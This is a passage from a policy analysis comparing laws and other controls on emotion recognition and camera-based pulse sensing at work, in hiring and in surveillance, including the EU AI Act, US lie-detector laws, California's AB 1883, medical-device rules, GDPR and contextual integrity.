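The Commission interprets the ban as covering intentions as well as emotions, to keep it consistent with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. The Dutch data protection authority interprets it the same way. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the ban seems to leave out intentions, and criticises the Commission for not defining them. One of the Commission's examples combines emotion and intention, with software that infers that a student "is furious and about to become violent". The second part is a prediction about what the student will do.

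The large fines give the literal reading some force, since a company facing a penalty of 7% of its turnover would probably argue that nobody should be punished on the basis of a word that lawmakers left out. But that reading would let an employer rename most emotion products as predictions of behaviour, and the ban would then achieve little. The dispute matters particularly for lie detection in job interviews. Software that flags lies by first detecting nervousness infers an emotion on either reading. If a neural network goes straight from video to "deceptive", whether the ban applies may depend on whether deceit counts as an intention.

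It is also unclear how the ban applies to products in which emotion recognition is a secondary feature, such as a program that transcribes meetings and also labels speakers' moods. A footnote in the Commission's guidelines suggests that when a company sells a system, the capability to infer emotions may be enough for the ban to apply. If so, a vendor would have to remove the feature or disable it for employers and schools.

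### The case for a wider ban and the objections

ARTICLE 19 and other human rights groups campaigned for a complete ban during negotiations on the Act. The EU's data protection authorities took nearly the same position in a joint opinion, which called the inference of emotions by AI "highly undesirable" and supported exceptions only for well-specified uses such as health or research.

The European Commission had to consider the question again in its first annual review of the banned list, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Its consultation drew 547 responses, and slightly more than 10% proposed additional bans. That figure probably understates support for new bans, because the Commission counted respondents who didn't comment on the question as satisfied with the current list. Many suggestions concerned emotion recognition, and several respondents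 wanted it banned in sensitive settings such as migration.

The Commission replied that it had no empirical evidence that high-risk rules were insufficient to protect people's rights, so it saw no immediate need to change the law, but it marked the issue for further consideration. Most member states that took part in the discussion also thought it was too early to amend the list.

Caution is reasonable for a law this new, but evidence of that kind could not have existed when the report appeared in May 2026, because the high-risk rules did not yet apply to anyone. Two months later, the EU postponed them to December 2027. Until then, a border agency could introduce emotion recognition without being subject to the ban or to most of the duties meant to make a ban unnecessary.

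Companies have objected more successfully to the high-risk rules than to the ban. They were the largest group of organisations in the consultation, with 150 responses, but most respondents didn't ask the Commission to remove any prohibition. Complaints about the cost of compliance did change the law. Companies were supposed to meet the high-risk requirements by following technical standards, but those standards were late, and so were the national bodies that would check the products.

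### New dates and early enforcement

The EU responded with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. According to its preamble, the delays caused a burden "heavier than expected".

| Rule | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
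| High-risk duties for emotion recognition and other listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates. The amendment also added two bans to Article 5, both in force since 2 December 2026. In *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, Jarovsky (2026) describes them as covering software that generates sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and software that generates child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers added to the list of bans in 2026 but did not extend the ban on emotion recognition.

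Enforcement has barely begun. The ban has applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it took effect only in August 2026, and that May member states were still choosing the authorities responsible. In September, Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections concerning prohibited AI practices. Telemarketing was one of the industries involved. No fine under the emotion recognition ban had become public by early December 2026.

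Employers may still be using emotion recognition despite the lack of fines. For its review, the Commission examined 3,791 AI incidents reported worldwide between January 2024 and May 2025, and found emotion recognition at work among those that Article 5 might cover. Most of the reports came from the media, which are unlikely to hear about voice software in an ordinary call centre.

The clearest precedent came before the Act, in 2022, when Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank for using AI to analyse emotions in recorded customer calls and ordered it to stop. The authority applied existing data-protection law and stressed that the bank's employees were vulnerable because they were subordinate to their employer.

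## What do laws outside the EU restrict?

Outside the EU, most laws that apply to emotion recognition were written for other technologies, such as lie detectors or face identification. The main exception is in California, where, from 1 January 2027, employers may not use AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotions. Congress limited physiological testing of workers in 1988, when it banned most private employers from using lie detectors. Some states, including Massachusetts, had restricted lie detectors earlier.

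### The 1988 polygraph law

At a U.S. Senate hearing before the ban, Senator Edward Kennedy said experts projected more than two million lie detector tests a year, mostly by private employers testing ordinary workers. FindLaw cites an estimate of four million polygraph tests a year, 70% to 80% of them for hiring.

The US *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* prohibits private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting that a worker or applicant take a lie detector test, and from using the results of one. Employers can't punish someone for refusing, and workers can't sign the protection away in an employment contract. The Department of Labor can fine employers (the original maximum was $10,000), and workers and applicants can sue within three years.

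The Act covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and "any other similar device" used to judge honesty. A camera that rated applicants' truthfulness from their pulse would probably qualify, but one that rated only their stress probably wouldn't unless the employer used the score to judge honesty. The rule for voices is stricter, because federal regulations (eCFR) count any system that uses voice stress analysis as a lie detector, even if nobody gives an opinion on honesty. It is unclear whether this covers modern software that rates the stress in a call-centre agent's voice.

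Government employers are exempt, and federal agencies may give polygraph tests to some contractors' staff in defence and intelligence work. Companies that supply guards, armoured cars or alarm systems may test certain applicants, as may companies that make or distribute controlled drugs. Any employer investigating a theft or similar loss may also ask an employee to take a test if the employee had access to the property and the employer reasonably suspects them.

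These exemptions for private companies allow only the polygraph, which the Act defines as an instrument that records heart activity, breathing and the skin's electrical response together. A colour camera can't record the skin's electrical response, so a security company that may polygraph its applicants couldn't use a camera instead. The company must also show applicants the questions in advance and let them stop at any time, and can't reject anyone on the result alone.

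Cross (1989), in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, expected the law to eliminate 85% of polygraph tests, and reported that employers were already exploring alternatives such as written honesty tests, which the ban doesn't cover. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, estimated that 5,000 to 6,000 businesses used written tests, mainly for jobs such as shop work. According to FindLaw, employers were giving up to five million of them a year by 1990. Without a count from before the ban, it's unclear how many of those tests replaced a polygraph, but many applicants for low-paid jobs still had to pass a test of their honesty.

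### When a video interview counts as a lie detector

Massachusetts has a broader law that also covers written honesty tests. It requires job applications to include a notice of the ban, and violations can carry damages of at least $500 per person in some cases. Nobody sought to enforce the notice rule for nearly 40 years, until April 2023, according to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024).

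One of the first cases concerned HireVue, a video interview company. Brendan Baker's interview for a job at the pharmacy chain CVS included questions such as "What does integrity mean to you?" He alleged that AI then analysed his facial expressions, eye contact and voice. New England Biz Law Update (2024) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss his claim that CVS had left out the notice.

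A later applicant, Mozart Saint Cyr, sued JPMorgan Chase over a HireVue interview with less success. According to *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal*, by the employers' law firm Fisher Phillips, the judge dismissed the lie detector claim because Saint Cyr had shown only that the software could detect deception, not that the bank used it for that purpose. The judge sent the claim about the missing notice to a state court.

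Under this ruling, the same software can be legal for one employer and illegal for another, depending on why each uses it. Applicants can rarely find out an employer's reasons. Fisher Phillips advises employers to record each tool's purpose and to avoid vendors who advertise "deception detection". Following this advice would also make it harder to prove that an employer used a tool illegally.

### What California's law covers

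Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Assembly Bill 1883 (AB 1883) on 30 September 2026. It bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict a person's emotional state, or to collect "neural data". CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces the final text and the earlier versions.

ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes California's law as a ban on predicting emotions from biometric data, but the law isn't limited to biometric data. It defines a surveillance tool as almost anything, other than a person watching, that collects employees' data, communications or behaviour. Software that judges employees' moods from their emails would therefore be illegal in California, although the EU's ban doesn't cover text.

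Unlike the polygraph law, this law covers state and local government as well as companies. But it protects only current employees, not job applicants or independent contractors, so a Californian company could still score applicants' expressions in interviews.

Neural data means information from measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system that is "not inferred from nonneural information". A headband that records brainwaves clearly collects neural data. A pulse reading from a camera seems to fall outside the definition, because the camera records skin colour and nerves influence the pulse only indirectly. HR Brew's *California lawmakers look to curb use of emotional AI at work* suggests that neural data includes facial expressions and voice characteristics, which is hard to reconcile with that definition.

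A stress score calculated from the same pulse may still be illegal as an inference about someone's emotional state, a phrase the law doesn't define. As under the EU's ban, an employer could call stress a physical condition or collect only heart-rate variability. The bill's first version would have made this harder because its definition of emotion recognition named heart rate and skin conductance, but the author removed that definition in April.

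### The safety clause

The law doesn't prohibit an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This wording has at least two plausible readings.

On the narrow reading, the condition at the end applies to every tool, so a safety tool is legal only if it neither infers emotions nor collects neural data. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) reads the clause this way. On the broad reading, the condition applies only to "otherwise", so an employer may use any tool for safety, even one that infers emotions. The trade publication HR Dive reports only that the law permits surveillance tools to ensure safety.

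The comma before "or otherwise" favours the broad reading. So does the usual assumption that lawmakers intend every clause to have an effect, because on the narrow reading the clause only confirms that tools outside the ban are legal. The bill's history is less clear. Until July, the safety clause expressly excluded AI that made inferences from workers' emotions or neural data. Lawmakers then dropped that exclusion, perhaps to allow such tools. But they did so while narrowing the whole bill to emotions and neural data, and may have thought that the reference to the ban had the same effect. A broad safety exception would also create a large loophole, since an employer could describe most monitoring of anger or stress as preventing violence.

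The outcome matters most for devices like SmartCap, a headband that estimates miners' fatigue from brainwaves. On the narrow reading, a Californian mine may not use it on employees, even if it prevents accidents. A camera that detects drowsiness from the eyelids would probably be legal on either reading, because it collects no neural data and fatigue isn't normally considered an emotion. The narrow reading would therefore ban one fatigue monitor and allow another because they use different sensors.

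The exemption for defence work is clearer. It covers the development of aircraft and of products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes, but only in operations where a federal law, regulation or binding contract makes the tool reasonably necessary. A defence contractor couldn't rely on it to monitor moods in its customer service department.

### What lawmakers removed

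The first version would also have banned gait recognition and any facial recognition except to unlock devices and doors. It would have stopped employers from using surveillance to identify workers engaged in legally protected activity, such as organising a union, or to infer characteristics such as religion or disability. Lawmakers loosened the facial recognition rule in May, then removed all these limits in July in response to concerns that the bill was too broad.

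In August they removed independent contractors and workers' right to sue for damages. They also narrowed the ban, which had covered tools "capable of" recognising emotions. The final law bans using a tool for that purpose, so an employer may buy software with an emotion feature as long as nobody uses it on staff. An inspector would have to find out which features the company had switched on.

Public prosecutors can enforce the law, as can California's Labor Commissioner, who mainly enforces wage laws. Legislative staff estimated that enforcement would cost the commissioner's division about $2.5 million a year. The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, and a court can also award punitive damages. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If a call centre scored 200 agents on each of 250 working days in a year, the maximum penalty would be $500 for a single violation, $100,000 for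 one per agent, or $25 million for one per agent per day.

One clause of AB 1883 still mentions an employee recovering a penalty, although lawmakers had removed the section that let workers sue. Employees may be able to sue through the Private Attorneys General Act, a separate state law that lets them seek civil penalties under the Labor Code. They would first have to discover the monitoring, which AB 1883 doesn't require employers to disclose.

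### The arguments over the bill

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, argued that AI can watch workers constantly and that emotion software may misread cultural differences, for example by labelling some ways of speaking "aggressive". The campaign group Oakland Privacy told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the state's general privacy law does not cover public employees or the staff of smaller companies. The Senate's privacy committee cited research by Emily Zitek at Cornell University, which found that people monitored by AI complain more and perform worse unless they see the monitoring as supporting their development.

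The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups objected to a blanket ban because some tools have legitimate uses, such as detecting unsafe driving or studying how employees walk to reorganise a warehouse. Local governments feared that the bill's broad definition of surveillance would cover ID badges and messaging programs, and that employees' lawsuits would be expensive.

Lawmakers addressed most of these objections by narrowing the bill. They removed the gait rule and workers' right to sue, and a badge reader that doesn't infer emotions or collect neural data is legal. The remaining objection is to the emotion ban itself. Software can usually detect unsafe driving or shouting without inferring anyone's emotions, which weakens the case for an exception. Business groups have a stronger argument about software that flags inappropriate behaviour towards customers, since the label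 "hostile" may describe an agent's conduct, emotion or both.

### Consent laws in Illinois and other states

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to get written consent before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one award for repeated collection by the same method, which greatly reduces an employer's potential liability for scanning an employee every day.

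The Act doesn't mention emotions or pulse, so whether it applies depends on how the software works. A program that maps the corners of the mouth to score a smile may create a scan of face geometry. The argument that no such scan is created is stronger for software that only averages the colour of the cheeks, although it usually has to locate the face first. Courts also disagree about whether the scan must be able to identify the person. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for Meta in *Zellmer v. Meta* because the face data at issue couldn't identify anyone.

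Consent also gives employees limited protection, because the Act lets employers make signing a condition of the job. A separate Illinois law, in force since 2020, requires employers to tell applicants when AI will analyse their video interviews, explain how it works and get their consent. Maryland requires a signed waiver before an employer uses facial recognition in an interview. In Texas, companies need consent to capture face geometry or voiceprints for a commercial purpose, but only the attorney general can enforce the rule. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 comes closest to covering a pulse reading taken by camera, since it protects data on vital signs, but it doesn't apply to people acting as employees.

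### Britain, China and South Korea

Britain has no specific ban on emotion recognition. In October 2022 its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned organisations against the technology. Stephen Bonner, then deputy commissioner, said of such products, "They may not work yet, or indeed ever." The ICO said it had yet to see any that complied with data protection law. In a 2025 strategy on AI and biometrics, it promised to hold systems that infer emotions or intentions from people's bodies or behaviour to a high standard.

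The ICO can back up a warning like this with a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of an organisation's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using face and fingerprint scans to check the attendance of more than 2,000 employees, partly because ID cards could have recorded attendance instead. Emotion software is harder to restrict in one respect, because British law gives biometric data special protection only when an organisation uses it to identify someone. A mood score may therefore get only the ordinary protection for personal data, though a pulse reading could qualify for special protection as health data.

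China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 treats biometric and health data as sensitive, and generally requires separate consent to use them. China's 2025 rules on facial recognition cover identifying people but not judging their feelings. In December 2025 the country's internet regulator proposed rules for AI companions that would require providers to assess users' emotions and step in when a user seemed to be in distress.

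South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, places duties such as risk management and human oversight on "high-impact" systems, including those used in hiring, but doesn't ban emotion recognition. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines.

### How the rules compare

| Law | Setting | What triggers it | Main exceptions | Enforcement |
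|---|---|---|---|---|
| US polygraph law | Private employers, including hiring | A device used to judge honesty | Government; polygraphs in security, drug companies and investigations of losses | Department of Labor; private lawsuits |
| Massachusetts lie detector law | Employers, including hiring | A device or written test used to judge honesty | Police tests in criminal investigations | Criminal penalties; private lawsuits |
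| California's AB 1883 | Public and private employers, current employees only | AI used to infer emotions or collect neural data | Some federal defence and aviation work; possibly safety | Labor Commissioner; public prosecutors |
| Illinois biometric law | Private companies in any setting | A voiceprint or face scan without written consent | Government and its contractors; many financial firms; patient data | Private lawsuits |
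| UK data protection law | Almost any organisation | Use of personal data, with stricter rules for health data and for biometrics that identify people | Separate rules for police and intelligence agencies | ICO; private lawsuits |
| China's personal information law | Public and private bodies | Use of personal data, with stricter rules for biometrics and health | Some staff management and public security uses | Internet regulator and other agencies |
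| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI businesses | High-impact uses such as hiring | National defence and security | Science ministry |

Video interview software that rates an applicant's enthusiasm from facial expressions would break the EU's ban. In California, AB 1883 wouldn't apply because the applicant isn't yet an employee. An Illinois employer could use the software with the applicant's consent, and a Massachusetts employer could use it if the aim wasn't to judge honesty. A British employer would have to convince the ICO that the software worked and that there was no less intrusive way to choose among applicants.

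## Which controls could govern a medical technique's move into surveillance?

Most of the laws on lie detectors, emotion software and biometrics apply when someone uses a product on workers, applicants or the public. Regulators and buyers can also intervene earlier, for example when a maker declares what a product is for, when a company reuses old recordings, or when a public agency signs a contract. The effect of each intervention depends on how the technique moves from one use to another.

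### How a technique changes use

The quickest route from medical use to surveillance is a software update, because the camera is already in place. The FDA (2026) cleared software from Presage Technologies, whose product the Houston team tested, for spot measurements of pulse and breathing in healthy adults during routine contact with health professionals. Presage also offers a kit to app developers. MLH's *Build with Presage*, a page for programming contest entrants, advertises heart rate, breathing and "focus" from a standard camera, and a way for any app to understand a person's "physical and emotional state". A developer could add those functions to an app that already has permission to use the camera.

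Wellness or safety claims allow other uses, such as the stress monitoring that employers offer as a staff benefit. *Anura™ for Employee Wellness*, from the Toronto company NuraLogix, promotes a 30-second face scan to employers as support for "workplace stress management", with a dashboard that combines results across the organisation.

Researchers and universities also license one method for many purposes. The University of Dayton's *Determination of Threat via a Single Image* offers a way to estimate stress from a single infrared picture, and lists airport and border security, law enforcement, worker fatigue and therapy sessions as applications of the same calculation.

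Medical approval can make other uses look better tested than they are. Knox Systems' *Presage Technologies Turns Any Camera Into Contactless Vital Signs Infrastructure* describes how Presage's "FDA-cleared" system gained FedRAMP authorisation, which US agencies require for cloud services, in 62 days. Presage's founder says this lets agencies use the system for healthcare, military readiness and "national security missions". FedRAMP assesses how well a service protects data, and the FDA assessed pulse and breathing readings at checkups. Neither assessed whether the readings would help a security agency identify anyone.

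Techniques don't always move from medicine to surveillance. NuraLogix grew out of University of Toronto professor Kang Lee's research on deception in children. According to The Globe and Mail's *NuraLogix's work on public surveillance tools raises concerns about cooperating with firms* (2021), Lee presented the method to US homeland security officials in 2016 as a covert way to reveal emotions linked to threat and deception. The officials suggested health care instead, and the company put lie detection aside. Two years later it agreed to work with Joyware, a Chinese surveillance company, on emotion recognition for places such as railway stations and airports, and on polygraph products for interrogations. NuraLogix's chief executive says nothing commercial came of the agreement, which expired in November 2020. In June 2026 the company obtained its first US medical clearance for the method.

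### What a medical clearance covers

How American law regulates a device depends on the use its maker intends. For most moderate-risk devices, the FDA decides whether a new product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, a process called 510(k) clearance. Camera software that measures pulse and breathing has its own category, which also requires the maker to test the software on people representative of its intended users, compare it with a contact device, and warn users about conditions that interfere with the reading.

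NuraLogix's clearance covers a software kit, the Anura Mobile Core SDK, which takes spot readings of pulse and breathing from adults who are relaxed, still and seated upright. The FDA's published summary describes use with the face 30 to 91 centimetres from the camera, in indoor light generally above 100 lux. In the company's test of 57 people, the root-mean-square error for pulse was 2.5 beats a minute, within the target of 3, while the error for breathing was 2.3 breaths a minute, slightly above the target of 2. The tested pulse range stops at 105 beats a minute, so the clearance does not support readings of a racing heart, which would matter most for detecting stress.

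The clearance doesn't extend to apps that customers build with the kit. Whoever makes such an app has to test it and obtain any clearance it needs. NuraLogix (2026) also states that its other health readings are for wellness, recreation or research unless they have their own clearance. NuraLogix's *Anura® Enterprise* lists about two dozen readings, including a "Mental Stress Index" and the risk of type 2 diabetes, in a product that the company says is not a medical device. A customer who has heard about the clearance could easily assume that it covers these readings too.

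### The wellness exemption

Since 2016, US law has not counted software as a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a non-binding guidance document issued in January, explains how the agency applies this rule and which other low-risk products it does not plan to regulate. It lists "relaxation or stress management" as a wellness purpose, so a company may claim that its app helps people manage stress, but not that it helps treat an anxiety disorder.

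The new guidance extends the policy to products that use optical sensing to estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or heart-rate variability, if the maker intends the readings only for wellness. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) points out that this departs from the FDA's position in mid-2025 that any product estimating blood pressure was a medical device. The maker can't claim medical accuracy, prompt clinical action or offer the product as a substitute for a cleared device. NuraLogix's list of disease risks appears to conflict with the policy, which generally excludes products that refer to specific diseases, except in claims about the benefits of a healthy lifestyle.

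Stress scores fit the exemption much more easily. Makers must validate any displayed values that resemble clinical ones, which would include a blood pressure of 128 over 82. A stress index from 1 to 5 resembles no clinical value, so on a plain reading of the exemption its maker needs no validation. Stress scores, which are the least tested of these measurements, may therefore face the lightest rules.

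The agency decides whether a product is low-risk by asking whether it pierces the skin, whether it is an implant, and whether its technology could endanger someone without specific controls, as a laser might. These criteria don't cover who sees the result, so a stress reading that could keep someone from being promoted counts as the same risk as one that only the user sees.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also relies on the maker's intended purpose, which regulators look for in the label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. Lifestyle and well-being software falls outside the regulation. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a system for recording brain activity that its maker, BioSemi, said wasn't for medical use. The Court held that a product for investigating a bodily process is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Britain's rules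 use much the same test, and its regulator doesn't usually treat software that monitors general fitness or well-being as a device.

If a company selling to employers in the EU describes its stress scan as a wellness product to avoid medical device law, it can't use the medical exception to the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace.

Device law is also weaker once a product has reached the buyer. An American employer who bought cleared pulse software and used it to look for nervous staff would generally not break device rules, because they mostly bind makers. In the EU, anyone who gives a device on the market a new intended purpose can take on the maker's legal duties. That covers a company that turns a fitness app into a diagnostic one, but probably not a buyer who uses a diagnostic tool outside medicine. The AI Act comes closer to covering the buyer. From December 2027, someone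 who changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk will have to meet the duties of a high-risk system's maker.

### When a pulse reading counts as health data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data however the maker labels the product that collects them. An organisation must state why it is collecting the data, and generally can't reuse them for an incompatible purpose without consent or a law that allows it. To judge compatibility, it must consider how closely the purposes are related, its relationship with the person, how sensitive the data are and how the reuse could affect the person. A hospital that films patients to check their breathing would fail this test if it sent the recordings to their employers. It could more easily send them to researchers, because the GDPR treats scientific research as a compatible purpose if the organisation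 takes suitable precautions.

The GDPR gives stronger protection to health data, which it defines as data about physical or mental health that reveal something about a person's health status. In 2015 the EU's data protection authorities advised that a single unremarkable pulse reading, without the person's age or sex, need not count as health data, though readings over time may. It is therefore unclear whether the rules for health data cover a camera that records a stranger's pulse at 72 beats a minute and then deletes the figure, but they almost certainly cover a year of daily resting heart rates.

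A stress score is more likely to count as health data under the GDPR than a single pulse reading, because its maker presents it as information about the person's condition. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the GDPR's stronger protection for sensitive data also covers data that reveal sensitive facts only indirectly. In 2023 it added that this protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so a company can't escape it by arguing that its stress score is too inaccurate to reveal anything. A score labelled "focus" is harder to classify, even if software calculates it from the same heartbeats.

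Under the GDPR, an organisation can process health data only if it has one of the listed justifications, such as explicit consent or medical care. Regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to something their employer wants, so an employer can't easily rely on consent to justify a workplace scan. Police in the EU work under a separate directive that allows more reuse of data. Britain has kept most of the GDPR, but a 2025 Act lists new purposes, including detecting crime, that can automatically count as compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected.

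The rule against incompatible reuse covers data, not techniques. It could stop a hospital from reusing its recordings, but it wouldn't stop a company from reading a published paper, writing its own software and selling it to a border agency.

### Contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) argues that information should move according to the norms of the setting in which people share it. Her standard offers a way to judge a medical technique's move into surveillance without deciding whether the information is secret or which statute covers it. On this account, a patient loses no privacy when a doctor reads their pulse, because people expect this of medical care.

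Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each movement of information by five features. Filling them in for a ward check and a workplace scan makes the change easier to see:

| Feature | A nurse checks a patient's pulse | An employer offers a stress scan |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Patient | Employee |
| Sender | The patient, through the hospital's equipment | The employee, through a vendor's app |
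| Recipient | The people treating the patient | The vendor, with group results for the employer |
| Type of information | Pulse | Stress score |
| Terms on which it moves | In confidence, for treatment | As part of a staff benefit |

All five features change, though the camera and much of the software could stay the same. Nissenbaum argues that an organisation doesn't necessarily respect privacy by giving notice and letting people refuse. The terms on which information is passed on also matter when it seems public. You and a passer-by can see each other's faces in the street, but people filmed by a security camera can't see who is watching.

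In U of T News' *Could your face be a window to your health?*, Lee said his elderly parents in China sometimes don't want to tell him the truth about their health, but he can measure it while they talk on a video call. He meant this as an example of caring for relatives, but it is awkward by Nissenbaum's test. Although the recipient is still their son, the information no longer depends on what they choose to tell him. Lee also said that software could do this without a person's consent or knowledge, and called for legal or ethical guidelines.

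A further difficulty is that people have norms about health and feelings, but hardly any about the small changes in cheek colour that software uses to infer them. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms for raw data are adequate for what analysts infer from it, and warns that data with no obvious meaning can fall outside the norms altogether. People on a video call expect others to see their faces, but that doesn't mean they accept having their pulse measured.

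Nissenbaum's theory is less useful where people disagree about what a setting is for, and critics doubt that it can produce the judgments it is meant to produce. A jail, for example, has duties of both care and custody. Sending a wristband reading to a nurse fits the duty of care, and some people may think that sending one to a prosecutor fits the duty of custody. Nissenbaum accepts that the purposes of a setting are often its most disputed feature. Her five features help identify which changes need justifying, but people still have to argue about the justification.

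### How seven controls would have worked on earlier cases

| Control | Whom it binds | A case it could have changed | A case it would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban by setting | Vendors and users in that setting | Voice scoring of call-centre staff | iBorderCtrl |
| Ban by type of inference | Anyone who uses software to draw the inference | iBorderCtrl and AVATAR | Oxevision's bathroom alerts |
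| Validation in the setting of use | The maker or the buyer | SPOT, which grew before anyone had sound evidence for it | Use of accurate jail readings in court |
| Procurement review | Usually public bodies | The armbands in Fulton County's jail | Video interviews at private companies |
| Limits on access to models and data | Whoever receives them | NuraLogix's work with Joyware | Emotion labelling with freely downloadable models |
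| On-device processing | The maker, and the owner who sets up the device | Lorry cameras that send clips to managers | Jail wristbands, which must alert staff |
| Pulse filters and decoys | Nobody, unless a law or platform requires them | Possibly FAST's heartbeat sensor | Cameras in psychiatric wards |

A ban that applies to particular settings is the easiest control to enforce, because an inspector needs to know only where the software runs and what it infers. But a firm can exploit the ban's boundaries by describing irritation as fatigue, or by using a tool on customers in a room where staff are also speaking.

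A general ban on a type of inference applies in every setting, so a ban on software that judges honesty would cover both border checks and job interviews. A vendor could try to avoid it by selling a chart that lines up each question with the traveller's pulse and leaving the guard to draw the conclusion. Polygraph examiners already work this way, so the ban would have to cover tools sold for judging honesty as well as software that labels an answer a lie.

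Validation in the setting of use means testing the whole claim on the people, cameras and lighting the buyer will have. It would show if a stress detector works only on seated volunteers. A vendor can still inflate the results by dropping doubtful readings, testing equal numbers of stressed and calm people, or counting every arrest as a terrorist caught.

Systems that look for very rare targets may be impossible to test properly. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten percentage points, testers need roughly 62 real cases. If one traveller in a million plans an attack, they would have to screen about 62 million people and then find out about every attacker the system had missed. A rule that required this evidence before use would in practice ban such systems.

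Procurement review makes officials justify a system in public before they buy it. Oakland, California, went further in 2018 by requiring its city council to approve new uses of surveillance technology that the city already owns. The requirement also covers software updates. Such a rule might have brought Fulton County's armbands to the commissioners' attention before prisoners wore them. Agencies can avoid review by accepting a free trial, or by using a contractor's equipment where the rules cover only equipment the agency owns. Reviewers also need someone who can tell an approval for data security from evidence that a product works.

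### Limits built into the technology

Google restricts access to the face videos and the small trained model it released with its phone study. According to Teasley and Poh, researchers need approval from an ethics board and must meet data protection requirements. They may use the videos only for non-commercial research and may not try to identify anyone. These terms protect the participants well but do less to control the technique, since the published paper explains how the system works and an ethics board might well approve a study of lie detection.

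Access limits are stronger when the software runs on the supplier's servers. The Globe and Mail reports that Joyware could no longer experiment with NuraLogix's system once the agreement ended, because it lost access to the engine that analyses the recordings. But that control depended on NuraLogix, which had granted the access in the first place. Presage similarly limits its cleared product to phones that the company manages, but its developer kit is available through a free account.

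On-device processing keeps the video on the phone or camera that recorded it. Teasley and Poh suggest that future systems do this and also check that the face belongs to the device's owner, which would stop a phone from secretly measuring the person opposite. On-device processing protects people less when someone else owns the device. An employer's tablet, for example, could process the video itself and still send the stress score to a manager.

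Deleting the picture of a person's face may not protect their health information either. In InsuranceNewsNet's *NuraLogix*, the company promotes face scans for insurance underwriting and explains that the applicant's face doesn't appear, only pixelated images of blood flow. But the insurer wants to know about the applicant's health, which the blood flow might reveal.

Filters can alter the pulse signal. *Intervention-Based Self-Supervised Learning* (Niu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that estimates the pulse in a face video and then adds an opposite colour change, so that the skin darkens when it would have brightened. The researchers built it to train better pulse readers, but the same step could hide a pulse from others.

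The added wave must be timed precisely to cancel the pulse. If it has the right strength but is late by a fraction *f* of a heartbeat, the share of the pulse that remains is 2 × sin(180° × *f*). At 72 beats a minute, a delay of one frame in a 30-frame-per-second video is 4% of a beat and leaves about a quarter of the pulse. A delay of a sixth of a beat leaves the pulse at full strength. The software can also insert a new pulse after removing the old one, so a recording could show a calm heartbeat that the subject did not have.

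A filter helps only people who control the video before others receive it. A video-call company could build one in, which would prevent the measurement Lee described, but a traveller can't install one on an airport's camera. A filter also leaves facial expressions unchanged.

A person can wear a decoy to hide their heart rate from radar and sound sensors. Gao and colleagues built a soft, air-driven device that fits in a pocket and makes small movements like heartbeats, at rates set by a secret key. A sensor with the key can filter out the false beats. The key is meant to let a doctor's radar still work, since an earlier wearable misled every radar. In tests on 13 people, radar had an average error of 21.3 beats a minute without the key and 5.8 with it. For sound sensing, the errors were 42.0 and 9.7. Even the readings taken with the key were less accurate than those of a good camera.

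The decoy worked at distances of 30 to 150 centimetres. It wouldn't hide the pulse from an ordinary camera, which detects changes in skin colour, and a jail could confiscate it. People with the least power to refuse monitoring would also find these defences hardest to use.

### Restrict the capability early, or only harmful uses?

Supporters of early restriction argue that rules made after a system is in place come too late. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that people can't foresee a technology's harms while it is still easy to change, and that by the time the harms are plain, changing it has become expensive. English psychiatric wards fit this pattern fairly well. By Stop Oxevision's account, NHS England had heard concerns about the cameras by early 2021 but first wrote to trusts in 2023, and regulators kept passing responsibility to one another. By then, hospitals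 had bought the equipment and changed how staff worked.

NuraLogix returned to security work two years after it had put lie detection aside, which is another reason not to rely on good intentions.

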